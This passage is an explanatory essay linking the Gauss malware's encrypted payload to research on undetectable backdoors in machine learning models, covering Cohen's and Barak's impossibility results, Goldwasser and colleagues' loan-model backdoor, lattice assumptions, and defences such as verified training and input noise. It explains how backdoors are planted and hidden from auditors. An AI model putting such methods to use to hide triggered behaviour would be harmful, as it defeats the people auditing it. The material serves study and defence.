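By the end of July 2012, Kaspersky had found files from Gauss on about 2,500 computers, including 1,660 in Lebanon, 483 in Israel and 261 in the Palestinian Territory. These figures cover only Kaspersky's customers, so the real number was probably much higher. The readable code contains commands to intercept data used with several Lebanese banks, including the Bank of Beirut, which fits the concentration in Lebanon.

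The code also connected Gauss to Flame. Both programs disguise the names of standard library classes, with some identical disguised names, and decrypt their text with very similar routines. The developers had left a folder path in one module showing that a Windows user called "flamer" had compiled it. Kaspersky concluded that the same "factory" had produced both programs and that a state had most likely sponsored Gauss. The shared code is good evidence of a common origin but much weaker evidence of state sponsorship.

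Analysts know only what the check reveals about the payload. The check probably looks for one specific program, whose name begins with an unusual character. Kaspersky noted that the encrypted block is big enough to hold code for a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment. But many other kinds of code would fit in the same space, so the size doesn't indicate what the payload does.

Analysts also failed to explain some of the readable code. One module installs a font called Palida Narrow. Kaspersky could describe exactly how the module creates and registers the font, but not why.

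### Two impossibility results about programs

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect detector $D$. Anyone with a copy of $D$ can write a program that applies it to itself:

```
if D says this program is a virus:
    do nothing
else:
    spread
```

This program spreads if $D$ classifies it as harmless and never spreads if $D$ classifies it as a virus, so $D$ is wrong either way.

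Cohen's argument rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but analysts don't need one. They can make occasional mistakes, or decide that a file needs more work. Kaspersky identified Gauss as malware without reading its payload. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to a language model with a limit on prompt length, because such a model has a finite number of possible inputs and a tester could in principle try them all. In practice this would take too long, since there are about $10^{45}$ possible prompts of just nine tokens.

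The other result favours the analyst. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that perfect, general-purpose obfuscation is impossible. A perfect obfuscator would turn any program into a "virtual black box", whose code reveals nothing that couldn't be learned by running it. Barak and colleagues constructed programs that no obfuscator can protect in this way. Roughly speaking, each reveals a secret when given the code of any program that behaves as it does. Someone who has the obfuscated code can therefore learn the secret by giving the program a copy of itself, which someone who can only run the program cannot do.

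These programs are highly artificial, so the result doesn't guarantee that analysts can read any particular piece of malware. For example, a program that only checks a password can hide the password well by storing its hash, as long as the password is hard to guess. Gauss hides its folder names the same way.

Cryptographers have since developed a weaker kind of protection called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This hides how a program works, but not what it does. Asghar and colleagues prove that an obfuscator that preserves behaviour can't defeat a detector that runs programs and compares their outputs, if a feasible number of inputs is enough to distinguish the malware from harmless programs. Gauss escapes such a detector because its payload runs only on its target,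 and a backdoor with a rare trigger escapes for the same reason.

### What "undetectable" means for a model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

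The bank wants a test $T$ that outputs 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{honest})=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible for every test that runs in a feasible time. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-positive rate. So a scanner that caught 88 per cent of these backdoors would also have to flag almost exactly 88 per cent of clean models. "Negligible" and "feasible" describe what happens as models grow, so the definition gives no figure for a model of a particular size.

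The proofs cover three cases:

| What the inspector has | Models covered | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| The same | Random ReLU networks, which also have one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard |

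A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problem is to find short steps between them. The planted clique problem is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, that has been hidden in a large random network.

The backdoors in the last two rows are more surprising because the inspector can see everything. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that an inspector with the weights can also run any test that needs only inputs and outputs. The company can even run the agreed training program on the agreed data, because it only has to tamper with the random numbers.

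But both kinds of network are far simpler than a language model. The random numbers become the weights of the first layer, and these keep a known distribution. A language model has many layers, and training changes nearly all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. They state that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, but they prove this only for some backdoors and don't establish how many others can be detected.

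Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a different objection to the lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the company no advantage over an outsider.

Four later papers extend the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers networks produced by any training method, provided that the developer applies indistinguishability obfuscation before release, and extends the idea to language models under a further assumption. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) moves from single-layer networks with random weights to already trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels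 Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks, but only conjectures that the backdoors are undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even unlimited computing time would barely help an inspector of certain deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.

None of these results covers a language model that a developer trains and releases in the ordinary way. Kalavasis and colleagues come closest, but they describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and even the honest models in their setting have to be obfuscated.

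### What depends on the lattice assumption

Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard, so a new algorithm could undermine the result for random Fourier features. But the assumption is widely trusted, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptographers examined such assumptions extensively while setting standards for encryption that resists quantum computers. Some encryption schemes use structured lattices, whose regularities make the schemes more efficient. An attack that works only on structured lattices would not refute the assumption Goldwasser and colleagues rely on, because they assume only that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard.

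If an attack did extend to arbitrary lattices, the results in the other two rows of the table would still hold, because they rest on different assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof that the backdoor is undetectable, which needs no such assumption, would also hold, but there would no longer be a guarantee that only the person who trained the model can exploit it.

### Encrypted code and hidden backdoors

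Encrypted code is usually easy to notice, because its bytes look random and an analyst can often find the routine that decrypts them. It is weak evidence of malice, though, since companies also encrypt code to protect their products. Asghar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise this kind of obfuscation and applied it to 200,000 malicious and 200,000 harmless programs. It flagged 10.9 per cent of the malicious ones and 6.5 per cent of the harmless ones. If 1 per cent of all files were malicious, a flag would raise the probability for a particular file only to

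$$\frac{0.01\times 0.109}{0.01\times 0.109+0.99\times 0.065}\approx 1.7\%$$

Kaspersky had much better evidence against Gauss, because it could read the code around the payload. It also knew exactly which bytes it had failed to read. But if a model contains the strongest kind of backdoor, every feasible test gives the same results as it would for a clean model, so an auditor has no reason to keep looking.

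The backdoor in the first row of the table is more like Gauss. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it from someone who has the weights, so an auditor might notice the part of the network that checks for the key. Even then, the auditor would have no efficient way to find an input that passes the check. But the behaviour behind the check isn't encrypted, so the auditor, unlike Kaspersky, could probably activate the backdoor by changing the check's result inside the network and watch what it does.

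Users can also protect themselves from Gauss without understanding it. They can delete the whole program, including the encrypted part, and lose nothing. A bank that suspects its loan model has a backdoor faces a harder problem, because it wants to remove the backdoor and keep the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this. One is to prevent the backdoor by making the company prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly. This goes further than the signed records in the previous sections, which show only what a developer claims. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the company could still plant the backdoor through them. The bank could supply these numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof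 takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The bank must also know how the model should be trained, and it may not if it hired the company for its expertise.

The bank could also train the model a little more, in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but this may fail. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of such training. But the bank would notice that its model had stopped learning, which would be suspicious. In 2022, it was an open question whether the backdoors that escape full inspection can also survive further training.

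The third method works while the model is in use. The bank adds random noise $z$ to each application $x$, runs the model $h$ on several noisy copies and averages the results, which approximates

$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\,[h(x+z)]$$

Suppose the backdoor approves a loan when the company changes the amount from 20,000 to 20,017 dollars. If the bank adds or subtracts a random whole number of dollars up to 500, only about one copy in 1,001 will still contain the trigger, and the average will hardly change. The bank can do this without knowing what the trigger is or whether there is one.

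The bank needs to know roughly how large a change the backdoor relies on. If the company learns how much noise the bank adds, it can design a backdoor that relies on larger changes. The bank could then add more noise, but the model would make worse decisions about honest applications.

This kind of noise works better on numbers than on text. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to reword each prompt. Rewording might remove a fixed trigger phrase, such as Gaperon's three Latin words, but it probably wouldn't remove a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a user's extreme views.

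### Traces left by ordinary training

Researchers planted most of the backdoors in earlier sections more simply, by training a model on examples of the hidden behaviour. The proofs don't cover backdoors planted this way. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a backdoor would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing "spectral" methods can often find the poisoned examples. These methods record a model's activations on its training data and look for a group of examples that differs from the rest along one direction, so an outside auditor without the training data can't use them.

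Other traces remain in the model itself, such as the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner looks for and the weight changes that Khilar's method reads. A careful attacker can suppress some of these traces, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did.

There is therefore no guarantee that a backdoor planted through training examples will stay hidden, or that an auditor will find it. For ordinary language models, detection still depends on how carefully the attacker hides the backdoor and what the auditor can compare the model with.
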